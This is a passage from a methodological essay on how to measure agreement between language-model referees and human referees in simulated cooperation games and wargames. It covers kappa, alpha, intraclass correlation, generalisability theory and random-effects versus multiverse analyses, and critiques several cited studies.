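The human referees should work from the same text as the model, including its instructions, the state of the scene and the earlier rulings. They shouldn't learn what happened next, because someone who knows that the village later fell apart may be more likely to rule that Ben caught Ana. This tests the model's judgement on equal terms, but it may put the people at a disadvantage. Epstein points out that a human umpire who rules freely in a professional wargame is an expert who knows the whole game, while his language-model referees saw only a short brief, the action and their own earlier rulings. A study with enough volunteers could give some of them the full log as well. If those referees disagreed with the model more than the others did, that would suggest that the software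 leaves something important out of the prompt.

Human referees should give their rulings before seeing the model's or each other's, since a plausible answer is easy to accept. They also shouldn't know the study's hypothesis or have written the model's instructions. At least two people need to rule on each action, because 80 per cent agreement between the model and one person is poor if two people would agree 98 per cent of the time, but as good as anyone could expect if they would agree only 80 per cent of the time. Giving each person a few of the same cases again a week later provides a noise floor for the human referees too.

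When dice decide the outcome, the human referees should state the chance of success before anyone rolls. Comparing only outcomes would hide much of the difference between their odds and the model's, because the same roll would usually give the same result under both. When the ruling is a sentence, someone who doesn't know whether a person or the model wrote it has to sort it into a category.

### Four measures of agreement

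Percent agreement is the share of actions on which two referees give the same ruling, or 100 percent minus the flip rate. It is easy to understand, but two referees who both pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither pays attention to the action.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

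For pass-or-fail rulings, Pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two referees' pass rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows two invented studies of 200 rulings, each with 85 per cent agreement.

| | Both referees pass half | Both referees pass 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the action | 85 | 165 |
| Both fail it | 85 | 5 |
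| Only the person passes it | 15 | 15 |
| Only the model passes it | 15 | 15 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

With a 90 per cent pass rate, the person fails 20 actions and the model fails only 5 of them. If the failures are mostly tricks that a neighbour exposes, the model misses three-quarters of the cases that matter most to cooperation, which cannot be seen from the 85 per cent agreement. Kappa depends so heavily on the pass rate that it is a poor way to compare studies whose pass rates differ. A study should also publish the four counts, so that readers can see whether the disagreements concern passes or failures and whether they are mostly in one direction.

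Krippendorff's alpha, which the grader studies used for repeat runs, also works for comparing people with models. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement between rulings drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha can handle more than two referees and missing data, and it lets the researcher treat some disagreements as worse than others. For example, if the possible rulings are that nobody, one neighbour or the whole village notices a trick, a disagreement between "nobody" and "the whole village" should count as worse than one between "nobody" and "one neighbour".

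The intraclass correlation suits numerical rulings such as chances of success. It splits the variance of the numbers into differences between actions, differences in the referees' severity, and everything else:

ICC = V(actions) / (V(actions) + V(severity) + V(rest))

If a person gives five actions chances of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent, and a model gives them 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, the ordinary correlation is 1, because the two sets rise together. The intraclass correlation is 250 / (250 + 200), or 0.56, because the model is always 20 points harsher. Some researchers use a version that leaves V(severity) out of the formula, which gives 1 here, so researchers have to report which version they used. The intraclass correlation also falls when the sampled actions all have similar odds. The average difference in percentage points should be reported beside it.

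| Type of ruling | Example | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules settle it | How many coins are in the box | Share correct under the rules |
| Unordered categories, two referees | Whether Ben sees the coins | Percent agreement, kappa and the four counts |
| Ordered categories, or several referees | How many villagers notice | Alpha, with a stated scale of disagreement |
| A number | The chance that a speech calms the crowd | Intraclass correlation and average difference |

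A ruling on who witnessed an event can be split into one yes-or-no ruling for each villager, and small choices like this can considerably change the measured agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch's 2026 survey of 24 papers on AI graders, which Epstein summarises, showed that the same verdicts can produce very different agreement figures depending on how researchers treat ties, abstentions and invalid answers. It also showed that papers often don't report these choices.

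### How little 40 rulings can show

Epstein's 378 logged actions would suit an agreement study. He lists a human audit by someone who didn't write the rubric among the practices that AI evaluation could borrow from wargaming, but he marks it as untested.

If an auditor ruled on 40 of those actions and agreed with the model on 32, agreement would be 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 12 points. If the auditor and the model each passed 72 per cent of actions, roughly the rulebook's rate, kappa would be 0.50 with a margin of about 0.31, a range from little better than chance to very good agreement. Splitting the sample into four types of ruling would leave ten of each, and the margin for each type's agreement rate would be about 25 points.

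An audit of 40 rulings could still expose a referee that regularly misreads what players are trying to do. The auditor would need about 250 rulings to reduce the margin of error to 5 percentage points at 80 per cent agreement, and more if rulings from the same game tend to be right or wrong together.

### SANDKASTEN-I

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) reports evidence that looks much stronger, and it concerns a referee rather than a grader. The paper describes SANDKASTEN-I, a 30-billion-parameter language model for refereeing military wargames, and compares the model's rulings with those of three human adjudicators on 500 decisions from 25 historical wargames. The model's kappas with the three adjudicators were 0.87, 0.91 and 0.89, while those between the adjudicators ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. If the figures are right, the model agreed with the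 adjudicators about as well as they agreed with each other.

Imanov and colleagues do not explain what counted as the same ruling. A wargame ruling might be a simple success or failure, a level of casualties or a paragraph of narrative, and kappa can't be calculated until someone sorts the rulings into categories. Broad categories could hide large differences between rulings. The paper's conclusion describes the result as "89 percent adjudication inter-rater reliability", which blurs the difference between kappa and percent agreement. If 89 per cent were the raw agreement and every referee passed 90 per cent of actions, kappa would be only 0.39.

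The model may also have seen the answers in training. Its training data included 2,847 complete wargame transcripts from 1975 to 2026 and 45,000 expert adjudications, and Imanov and colleagues don't say that they excluded the 25 test games. They report 800 million tokens of wargaming data and 960 billion tokens processed in training, which would mean about 1,200 passes through the same text. Either one of these figures is wrong or the model had ample opportunity to memorise the transcripts. The human adjudicators may have known the games too. Imanov and colleagues don't say whether the adjudicators made new rulings for the comparison or whether it used their original decisions.

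The choice of statistic is a smaller problem. Imanov and colleagues say they used Fleiss' kappa, which normally gives one figure for a whole group of referees, but they report a separate figure for each person. The formula works with two referees, and it gives nearly the same answer as Cohen's kappa when their pass rates are similar. They give no margins of error. For 500 independent pass-or-fail rulings, with half passing, the margin would be about 0.04, so the differences between 0.87, 0.89 and 0.91 mean little, especially since rulings from the same wargame are not independent.

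Even if the kappa of 0.89 is accurate, it might not reflect good judgement. In Epstein's repeat runs, both Opus 5 and Gemini were more consistent when they adjusted the rulebook's result than when they ruled freely. SANDKASTEN-I combines rules with learned judgement, so if rules settled most of the 500 decisions, they could have produced most of the agreement. The paper doesn't report decisions settled by rules separately from those that relied on learned judgement.

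Nobody outside the project can check these possibilities, because the authors withhold the model and its classified training data and provide no link to the 500 decisions. A convincing test would use wargames played after the training data cutoff, with every ruling by the model and the three people published. Without such a test, the result is weak evidence even about SANDKASTEN-I, and it can't support a claim that general-purpose models referee as well as people do.

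### Wargame texts, cybersecurity exercises and game masters

In *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026), Meerveld and colleagues compared a language model with people on tasks close to refereeing. Wargaming experts compared texts written by each for various stages of a wargame, and the model matched or surpassed the people on every task where a comparison was possible. But the experts judged how useful the texts were, and a referee's text can be well written even when the ruling is unreasonable.

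Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education*, directly measured agreement between language models and humans, though in grading rather than refereeing. They ran simulated cybersecurity incidents for student teams and kept data from 23 of them. Two instructors marked each team's emails for organisation, suitability for the audience and correct English, scoring each 0, 1 or 2. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 marked the same emails by the same criteria.

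The instructors differed on 10 per cent of the marks, never by more than one grade. Their root-mean-square difference, a kind of average that gives large gaps extra weight, was 0.32. After a discussion they settled on a final mark, and compared with that mark, the error was 1.10 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 did much better, but its error was still more than twice the difference between the instructors. A marker who gave every team a 1 on everything without reading the emails would have an error of at most 1.00, which is lower than GPT-4o's.

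The study also illustrates why types of ruling need separate treatment. Švábenský and colleagues used a simple script to score completed tasks, such as blocking a malicious website, and used the models only where judgement was necessary. During the exercise, the instructors played the characters who answered the teams' emails, which is closer to refereeing, but the study did not compare their answers with a model's.

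According to War Room (2026), a few seminars at the US Army War College tried language models as referees in the 2026 academic year to speed up adjudication, but faster rulings are not evidence that the models agree with human referees.

Tabletop role-playing has many experienced human referees. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues reviewed 100 works on AI in wargames and placed most tabletop role-playing games among those that give players and referees the most freedom. They write that few people have tried to automate the construction or evaluation of such games. In some games, players can argue with the referee about a ruling before it takes effect, so an agreement study would have to show the human referees that argument too.

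Players in the CriticaLLM study complained that an AI game master often misunderstood their intentions. Asking experienced game masters to interpret the same words could help explain why. If they understood the players correctly, the fault would lie with the model, but if they were confused too, the players may have expressed themselves badly.

### Consistent but too harsh

A referee can agree with people about which actions are better than others and still be much harsher or more generous than they are. The clearest evidence of this comes from essay graders. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models each score 977 Portuguese essays three times, on the 0 to 1,000 scale of a Brazilian school-leaving exam. Nine models met the study's standard of repeatability with a single score, and the other three needed the average of two scores.

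The models differed widely in severity. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points higher than the human markers did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, a range of 219 points. Yet the correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56 for every model. It was slightly higher for Sonnet 4.6, the harshest, than for Llama (0.53 against 0.50). A researcher who chose a grader by correlation would not have seen the difference in severity.

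The intraclass correlation does reflect differences in severity. Using Sunkavalli's variance figures, it would be about 0.60 for single scores from two of these models, or 0.72 if the formula leaves out severity. Both figures measure agreement between models, not between models and people.

Sunkavalli compared models with humans on 1,400 English essays that two trained markers had each scored. The two markers' average scores differed by at most 1 per cent of the scale, while the averages of 11 models spanned 15 to 33 per cent of it, depending on the set of essays. The range among 11 markers will be wider than the gap between two, but on a measure that allows for this, the models' spread was still 8 to 15 times that of the trained markers.

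Asking for more scores from the same model doesn't correct its severity. Sunkavalli also tried calibration, which estimates a model's severity from its average difference from human marks on a few essays, then adjusts its other scores by that amount. Calibrating on ten essays reduced the models' average error on the Portuguese essays from 191 points to 167, and calibrating on 100 reduced it to 160. Most of the error remained because the models also disagreed with people about individual essays.

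Severity matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56 per cent of all the essays even though the human markers had passed them. Calibration on 100 essays cut this to 10 per cent, but Nova Lite then passed 16 per cent that the human markers had failed. A referee deciding whether a hasty repair to the village wall is good enough to hold faces the same difficulty.

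An experimenter could similarly calibrate a referee by comparing its odds with people's on a sample of actions. A single correction works only if the referee is equally harsh on everything. On two of Sunkavalli's four sets of English essays, the models were harsher on better essays, and on another set the pattern reversed. If a referee is harsh only on ambitious cooperative plans, adding the same number of points to all its odds will leave those plans at a disadvantage and make everything else too easy. The correction also applies to only one version of the model. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the average score fell by 133 points.

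Sunkavalli fixed the audit's main hypotheses before collecting data, but he kept the record in his own files and uploaded it to a public registry only afterwards, so no outsider can confirm the date. He added the calibration tests later. The human marks for the Portuguese essays came from practice websites that don't identify their markers. This makes the models' absolute harshness uncertain but doesn't affect the 219-point range between them. Rewording the English instructions substantially changed the order of the models from harshest to most generous. The study shows that consistent graders can differ greatly in severity, but the difference may not be the same size for referees.

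### When the human referees disagree

Many rulings in a cooperation study have no objectively correct answer, and competent people will disagree about them. One person may be consistently harsher than another, in which case their pass rates will differ. Someone may also change their mind from week to week, which the repeated cases will show. If people pass the same share of actions and rule the same way on repeated cases but still disagree about a particular case, the scene probably allows either ruling.

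Wargamers treat this last kind of disagreement as information. Epstein describes a method in which everyone estimates the odds alone, then they all reveal their estimates together, and the organisers record the spread as well as the median. In a related voting method, many "not sure" votes mark a result as important or divisive. An agreement study should offer a "not sure" option and report how often people use it, because forcing a choice makes doubt look like a firm ruling.

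Scoring a model by its agreement with people can also favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose 60 per cent of competent referees would rule that Ben catches Ana. Two competent referees chosen at random will then agree only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always rules "caught" will agree with a randomly chosen referee 60 per cent of the time, which makes it look better than a human referee. A model that rules "caught" in 60 per cent of runs matches the human split exactly but scores only 52 per cent. So a model that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other isn't necessarily a better referee, and may just give the most common ruling every time.

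A better test for contested rulings is whether the model's pass rate matches the share of people who would pass the action. Ten people are too few to estimate that share accurately for one action because the standard error is about 15 percentage points, but the experimenter can compare averages over a whole type of ruling. If the referee gives odds, the experimenter can compare them directly with the people's estimates.

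The choice of human referees also matters. Army officers may agree closely because they learned the same doctrine, and experienced game masters may favour whatever makes a good story. If a simulation is meant to predict what real villagers would do, agreement with any group of referees is only a substitute for observing how often real neighbours catch a cheat.

### From single rulings to a cooperation result

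High agreement on single rulings does not guarantee the same cooperation result. If a model and a person agree on 95 per cent of rulings and their disagreements are independent, a run of 40 rulings has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one disagreement. One may be enough to change the result, as the ruling on whether Ben catches Ana showed.

Small disagreements can also create a treatment effect. In the earlier example of offers of help, talking raised success by 20 percentage points under one referee and had no effect under the other. A model and a person could differ in this way and still agree on 90 per cent of rulings in each condition, with the same overall pass rate. An agreement study should therefore sample rulings from every condition and report, for each, how often the model's rulings were more generous than the human referees' and how often they were harsher.

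Low agreement doesn't necessarily change the result either, since players can often try again after a failure.

The direct test is to have people referee some complete simulations while the agents react to their rulings. This would be slow. Imanov and colleagues report that human adjudicators made 15 to 22 rulings an hour, so one person would need about two to three hours for a run with 42 actions and roughly 40 to 55 hours for twenty runs. Even with twenty runs, the results would be very uncertain because cooperation varies so much from run to run.

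Branching from saved states would make better use of the human referees' time. Each person would need to rule only once on each case, and the experimenter could branch only where people and the model disagree. The computer could then run as many continuations as needed to measure how much the disagreement changes cooperation.

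## Testing a cooperation effect across several referees

The main claim of a cooperation study is usually that two conditions differ, for example that villagers contribute more when they can talk beforehand. This claim can still hold when the referee is far too generous, as long as it is equally generous in both conditions. In this invented example, three referees each run the seed-money scene with and without a conversation first, and the village scores between 0 and 100.

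| | Villagers can talk | Villagers can't talk | Effect of talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referee A | 70 | 50 | +20 |
| Referee B | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| Referee C | 60 | 55 | +5 |

Scores under A are 10 points higher than under B in both conditions, so a researcher would find the same effect with either. The average score under C is close to that under A, but the effect under C is only a quarter of that under A. Perhaps villagers under C can always see into one another's hands, so they learn little from a conversation. The 15-point gap between the effects under A and C is a referee-by-treatment interaction, the amount by which a treatment effect changes from one referee to another.

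*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) sets out the same algebra for AI graders. When the same graders score two systems, their general harshness cancels out of the comparison and only the interactions remain. For example, differences in harshness between graders made up 16.7 per cent of the variance in Sunkavalli's Portuguese essay scores. Those differences would not affect a comparison between two groups of essays if each grader were equally harsh on both.

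Even if a referee is equally generous with and without talking, a ceiling on scores can produce an interaction between referee and talking. Suppose talking doubles the odds that an offer of help succeeds. Under a strict referee, the success rate rises from 50 to 67 per cent, a gain of 17 points. Under a generous one, it rises from 90 to 95 per cent, a gain of 5. The effect of talking therefore differs between the referees in percentage points but not in odds. Studies should state which scale they use, and avoid referees so generous or so harsh that scores can barely change.

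### A model of the effect

The effect of the treatment under referee j can be written as:

θⱼ = μ + dⱼ

Here μ is the mean effect over all the referees the researcher would accept, and dⱼ is the difference between referee j's effect and μ. These differences average zero and have variance τ², so τ is the typical size of the interaction.

The experimenter can only estimate each θⱼ, by running the simulation n times in each condition. If scores vary between runs with variance σ², the estimated difference between conditions has an error variance of 2σ²/n. Averaging the estimates from J referees gives a mean effect with variance:

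τ²/J + 2σ²/(Jn)

Extra seeds increase n, which reduces only the 2σ²/(Jn) part of the variance, while extra referees reduce both parts. With one referee, the variance never falls below τ², however many runs the experimenter adds. A study with one referee and a thousand runs may therefore report a tiny standard error, but it applies to the effect under that referee, not to μ.

The formula assumes that runs are independent and that the referees' departures from the mean are independent. Pairing seeds across the two conditions can reduce the contribution from run-to-run variation, but it does not change τ².

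### Five referees, worked through

Suppose five referees give effects of +18, +14, +11, +3 and −2 points. Each ran 30 simulations per condition, and scores within a condition have a standard deviation of 20 points. These numbers are invented, because no known cooperation study has swapped the referee in this way.

The five effects have a mean of 8.8 points and a standard deviation of 8.2, so the standard error of the mean is 8.2/√5, or about 3.7. With five referees, the t distribution has 4 degrees of freedom, so the 95 per cent interval for μ extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, from −1.3 to 18.9. We therefore can't rule out a mean effect of zero.

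Part of the spread between the referees is run-to-run noise. The variance of the five estimates is 66.7, and noise accounts for 2 × 20²/30 = 26.7 of it. The remaining 40 is the estimate of τ², which makes τ about 6.3 points.

A reader who plans to use a different referee needs a wider interval, because that referee's true effect will also differ from the mean, μ. The variance of true effects around μ is 40, and uncertainty in the estimate of μ adds 13.3. The square root of the total is 7.3, and multiplying by 2.78 gives an interval of −11.5 to 29.1, so talking could help a great deal under a new referee or do some harm.

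With only the first referee, the study would have reported an effect of 18 points, with an interval of about 8 to 28, and nothing in its 60 runs would have revealed the problem.

With only five referees, the estimate of τ is also very uncertain, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to about 23 points. If all five had the same true effect, noise alone would produce a spread at least as wide as the one observed about 4 per cent of the time, so the evidence that they differ is only moderate.

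### Generalisability theory

Educational researchers have long faced this problem with examiners and exam questions. Their method, generalisability theory, splits the error in a score by source. Brennan (2025) explains it with an invented writing test in *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module first printed in 1992. A facet is a set of similar conditions of measurement, such as the essay prompts or the raters. A variance component is the variance that comes from one source, such as raters ranking the same people differently.

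A generalisability study, or G study, estimates the components. A decision study, or D study, then uses them to choose how many prompts and raters a working test should have. In Brennan's example, true differences between people have a variance of 0.25. The person-by-prompt component is 0.15, the person-by-rater component is 0.04, and the residual is 0.12. With three prompts and two raters, the error in ranking people is:

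0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09

The generalisability coefficient is the share of the variance that reflects true differences, here 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. Doubling the number of prompts raises it to 0.82, less than the 0.85 predicted by the classical formula for lengthening a test. The formula assumes that all error shrinks together, but the rater error stays at 0.04/2 until the tester adds raters. Similarly, adding seeds to a cooperation study doesn't reduce the error that comes from having too few referees.

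Researchers usually use generalizability theory to measure people, but Shavelson and Webb's (1981) review, *Generalizability Theory*, describes a principle of symmetry under which they can measure any part of the design. In a cooperation study, researchers measure the difference between conditions and treat the referee as a facet.

In one example from their review, two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters then scored the interviews for anxiety. The survivor-by-interviewer component was 1.82, almost as large as the 1.84 for real differences between survivors, while the survivor-by-rater component was only 0.27. An interviewer can influence what a survivor says, as a referee influences what players do next, whereas a rater, like a grader, only scores the result. Two interviewers are too few for a precise estimate, but the example is a reason not to assume that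 interactions will be as small for referees as for graders.

### How many referees

The variance components from the five-referee example can serve as a pilot for a D study. The table assumes that τ² is 40 and σ is 20. The margin is half the width of the 95 per cent interval for the mean effect.

| Referees | Runs per condition for each | Total runs | Standard error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
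| 5 | 30 | 300 | 3.7 | ±10.1 |
| 5 | 300 | 3,000 | 2.9 | ±8.1 |
| 10 | 15 | 300 | 3.1 | ±6.9 |
| 10 | 30 | 600 | 2.6 | ±5.8 |
| 20 | 30 | 1,200 | 1.8 | ±3.8 |

Spreading the original 300 runs over ten referees produces a narrower interval than running the original five referees ten times as often. But it also makes each referee's own effect less certain, which matters if the researcher wants to know which referees reverse the finding.

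If the true mean effect is 8.8 points, an experimenter with 30 runs per condition needs about nine referees for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Even with unlimited runs, the experimenter would need seven referees.

Estimating τ well takes more referees than estimating the mean. Shavelson and Webb report simulations in which stable estimates of a facet's variance needed at least eight levels of that facet, which here would mean eight referees. Even with eight referees, if they showed the same spread as the five in the example, the interval for τ would run from about 1.6 to 16 points. Twenty referees would narrow it to between 3.4 and 11. The same problem applies to prompts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulated AI graders with three prompt wordings. Its estimates of the variance due to wording were correct on average, but any single study's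 estimate was imprecise.

Anand applied these methods to about 350,000 scores from AI graders. Nine graders scored the answers of up to 59 systems three times each, from 0 to 5. To check that averaging k graders divides the interaction variance by k, he compared the observed variance for groups of two and three graders with the prediction. The ratio of observed to predicted variance had a median of 1.01 and stayed between 0.93 and 1.11. For a fixed number of calls, it was always best to run each grader once. On questions from MT-Bench, the best number of graders rose from 4 with 120 calls to 10 with 1,080.

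Changing the graders' task improved reliability more than adding graders did. With a general scoring rubric, it took 18 graders to reach a generalisability coefficient of 0.8 on 30 MT-Bench questions. It took three with the benchmark's own instructions, its 1-to-10 scale and reference answers for some questions, and only one when graders compared two answers instead of scoring one. But comparing answers introduced an order bias, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

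Anand's paper is a single-author preprint with data available only on request, and his graders could not change the answers they scored. The number of graders he needed is therefore weak evidence of how many referees a cooperation study needs. His results still suggest that a designer should try to reduce τ before adding referees. In the seed-money scene, the designer could state in the rules who can see the coins, so that referees don't have to decide this themselves.

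### Epstein's decomposition

Epstein used the logic of generalisability theory to divide up the variance in his referees' rulings. He analysed the chance of success implied by each ruling that Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made on bare API calls under Semi-Rigid and Free.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between actions | 34.0% |
| Latitude | 0.2% |
| Model | 1.0% |
| Latitude-by-model interaction | 5.6% |
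| Residual | 59.2% |

The average chances of success explain why latitude and model have such small shares:

| | Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-Rigid | 71.4% | 75.3% |
| Free | 77.0% | 67.2% |

Moving from Semi-Rigid to Free raised the average by 5.6 points with Opus and lowered it by 8.1 points with Gemini, an average change of about −1 point across the two models. Epstein gives no intervals for the shares.

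The interaction in his table is between a referee's model and its instructions. It does not measure how the choice of referee changes a cooperation effect, so we can't use its 5.6 per cent as a value for τ².

Most of the changed rulings are in the residual. If one referee gives half the actions 20 points more than another does and the other half 20 points less, their averages are identical and the model's share of the variance is zero. Yet on shared dice, about a fifth of the outcomes would differ. Epstein's residual includes such disagreements as well as each model's inconsistency with itself. The total variance implied by the shares and averages would put the residual at about 11 percentage points on a typical ruling. Without a repeat run of Opus on bare calls, he can't separate real disagreement from noise.

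He found a starker case when he compared two harnesses for Opus. In the variance table, the interaction between latitude and harness accounted for 0.0 per cent of the variance in the implied chances, yet switching harness changed nearly three times as many outcomes under Free as under Semi-Rigid. Much of that difference may be noise.

Whether changed rulings matter to a treatment effect depends on how they fall across the conditions. Epstein's exercise had a treatment of its own, the standard of evidence that the actors accepted, with 126 actions under each standard. Adding up his results by game gives the number of outcomes that changed when Gemini replaced Opus:

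| Standard of evidence | Semi-Rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 11 | 19 |
| Reasoning traces | 6 | 24 |
| Traces backed by a second source | 13 | 23 |

These counts don't show how many failures became passes and how many passes became failures. Thirteen changes could alter the effect of the evidence standard if they all went in one direction, but might not if they nearly cancelled out. With three games per standard, even the differences between the counts may be due to chance.

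### Random effects or a multiverse

The calculation with five referees is a random-effects analysis, which treats the referees as a sample from a population and estimates what would happen with other referees. A multiverse analysis doesn't make that assumption. The researcher runs the study in every reasonable way and reports all the results. Ye and colleagues connect their own robustness tests to work of this kind in empirical research by Steegen and colleagues (2016) and Simonsohn and colleagues (2020).

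The two methods can give different impressions of the same data. The table shows each referee's effect with an interval from its own runs, as a multiverse analysis would report it, followed by the random-effects estimate.

| Referee | Own estimate | 95% interval | Random-effects estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +18 | 8 to 28 | +14.3 |
| 2 | +14 | 4 to 24 | +11.9 |
| 3 | +11 | 1 to 21 | +10.1 |
| 4 | +3 | −7 to 13 | +5.3 |
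| 5 | −2 | −12 to 8 | +2.3 |

Noise accounts for 40 per cent of the variance between the referees' own estimates, so the random-effects model moves each estimate 40 per cent of the way towards the mean of 8.8. The multiverse results show a reversal under referee 5, but the best estimate from the random-effects model is that talking helps slightly under that referee too, so the reversal may be only noise.

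A multiverse analysis does better when the effects don't resemble draws from a bell curve. In Ye and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the same change to a persona's format shifted cooperation by −75.2, −77.7, −35.7 and −1.3 points with four player models. A random-effects analysis of these four figures gives a mean of −47.5 and an interval of −105 to +10. Its lower end is impossible, since cooperation can't fall by more than 100 points, and its upper end would allow no effect at all. The list of four results is more informative: cooperation fell sharply with three models and hardly changed with the fourth. (These are results for players, with no language-model referee.)

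The number of simulations in a multiverse grows quickly. Five models, two latitudes, five wordings and two temperatures make 100 configurations, which need 6,000 simulations at 30 runs per condition. The usual summary, the share of configurations in which the effect is positive, is also easy to distort. In the example, that share is four out of five. Adding three more releases of the first referee's model, all with similar effects, would raise it to seven out of eight without providing any new evidence about other developers' models. The same additions would raise the random-effects mean from 8.8 to about 12.

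A study can use both methods on the same runs. Latitude has only a few possible values, and a researcher usually wants to know about each of them, so generalisability theory would call it a fixed facet. Shavelson and Webb recommend reporting results for each condition of a fixed facet separately, as well as the average. A cooperation study would therefore report separate effects for Semi-Rigid and Free, applying the random-effects calculation to the models within each.

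### Can a few commercial models count as a sample?

The interval for a new referee makes sense only if the tested referees represent some wider group. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats seven AI raters as a representative sample of a larger universe. But researchers pick models they know, can afford and can reach through an API, rather than drawing them at random.

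Shavelson and Webb quote a 1965 version of this objection from Jane Loevinger, who argued that experts choose test items deliberately and that nobody can sample at random from a population without some way of listing its members. They answer it with exchangeability, an idea from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. A researcher can treat conditions as random, even if nobody drew them at random, when conditions left out of the study could replace those included.

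A researcher can test this for referees by asking, before seeing any results, whether swapping the models' names would change what anyone expects. It might make no difference with four models from four developers, but it would if three of the four came from the same developer, because those three would probably give similar rulings.

Among five open-weight models that Anand tested as graders, those from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as those from the same family, after he adjusted for how each used the scale. Running the same model through a second provider produced only 1.4 to 5.0 per cent of the disagreement between different current models, so a second provider adds almost nothing to a panel. But mixing families didn't reduce the number of graders needed.

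When referees are similar, a study can underestimate how much their effects vary, and its data can't reveal the error. Suppose the five referees in the worked example share training data, and half the variance in their departures from the mean is common to all of them. The spread between them reflects only the other half, so the real τ² would be 80, twice the estimate of 40. The shared part shifts all five effects together, so adding more models of the same kind doesn't average it out. The standard error of the mean would be about 7.3 points, twice the 3.7 that the study reports.

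The answer also depends on which referees the researcher considers acceptable. With all nine of Anand's graders, which included an old model and a deliberately weak one, reaching a coefficient of 0.8 on 30 MT-Bench questions took 25 graders. With only the six current models, it took five. A finding will look fragile if the pool includes poor referees, and robust if all the referees are closely related models. Researchers should state which models they would have accepted and why, and they should exclude any model that can't follow the rules of the scene.

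A researcher who can't justify treating the referees as a sample from a wider population can treat them as fixed and make a claim only about them. In the worked example, the average effect under those five referees is 8.8 points, with an interval of 4.3 to 13.3, which excludes zero. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that intervals meant to cover new judges are too wide for claims about a fixed set, containing the right answer 99 to 100 per cent of the time instead of 95. The narrower interval is valid, but it can't support a claim about a sixth referee.

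Researchers who want to make the broader claim could get closer to a real sample by making the list Loevinger asked for. They could record every available model that passes a short test of the scene's rules, group the models by developer, and draw one at random from each of eight or more groups. The results would still apply only to models available at that time, since next year's releases may share tendencies that none of this year's have.

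## When sensitivity to the referee should overturn a finding

Whether a cooperation finding survives a change of referee depends on which rulings change and on what the researcher has claimed, so no single flip rate marks the point at which a finding becomes unsafe. Epstein's four-model panel changed 10.6 per cent of the rulebook's outcomes, yet three of the exercise's four published findings held in the same number of games. When Opus 5 adjusted the rulebook's results in an agent session, it changed only 5.0 per cent of outcomes, but one of those three findings held in fewer games.

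### Five kinds of claim

The claim that cooperation can occur needs only one sound example. If villagers fill the box in 3 of 100 runs under one referee and in none of 100 under another, the claim stands, because those three runs happened. Zero in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. If cooperation appears only when the referee reveals every contribution, the claim applies only to villages where everyone can see who gave. The claim fails if every example depends on a ruling that contradicts the scene, such as an event statement in which the villagers sign a pact that none of them proposed.

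A stated rate, such as villagers giving 70 per cent of their coins, is more sensitive to the choice of referee, because a harsh or generous referee changes it directly. The finding stands if the rates under all acceptable referees fall within a margin that the researcher chose beforehand, say 5 points. If the rates run from 55 to 75 per cent, the researcher can still report that range, or report 70 per cent as the rate under one named referee. But a comparison based on the rate may fail. If people in a similar experiment give 65 per cent, the agents look more generous than people under some referees and less generous under others, which overturns any claim about which group gives more.

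The claim that a treatment raises cooperation can hold even if cooperation rates vary widely between referees, as long as the treatment's effect stays positive. If the effect is large under some referees and small under others, its direction stands, but its size should be reported as a range. If the effect appears only under Semi-Rigid referees, the claim applies only to that latitude. A reliably negative effect under an acceptable referee overturns the general claim. In the invented study with five referees, the interval for the mean effect ran from −1.3 to 18.9 points, so the general claim lacked support, but nothing had refuted it.

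The effect of a change of referee on a ranking depends on the gap between the agents. An agent that leads another by 20 points under one referee and by 8 under a second keeps its place. If a lead of 2 points becomes a deficit of 3, and repeat runs vary by that much anyway, the researcher can say only that the two agents are close. The ranking should be overturned if the lower agent reliably wins under an acceptable referee. In a table of 25 agents, the top few places may be secure while the order in the middle is unsupported, so the table may need several verdicts.

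A claim about a named mechanism is the hardest to support, because an effect can stay the same while its cause changes. Suppose talking raises contributions by 15 points under two referees, but villagers expose cheats in conversation under one, while under the other they expose nobody and simply keep their promises. Exposure can't explain the second result, so the claim that it is the general mechanism fails. The claim would stand if talking led to more exposures under every referee and the effect shrank whenever the experimenter made exposure impossible. If this happened only in villages where neighbours can see one another's hands, the claim would narrow to those villages. Ye and colleagues give a similar warning about simulated echo chambers, where clusters of like-minded agents could form in every run but contain different agents each time.

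### The fate of four published findings

Epstein traced his referees' changed rulings through to the findings that the exercise had published. The results are direct evidence about referees, though not about cooperation. Each finding is an event that may or may not happen in a game:

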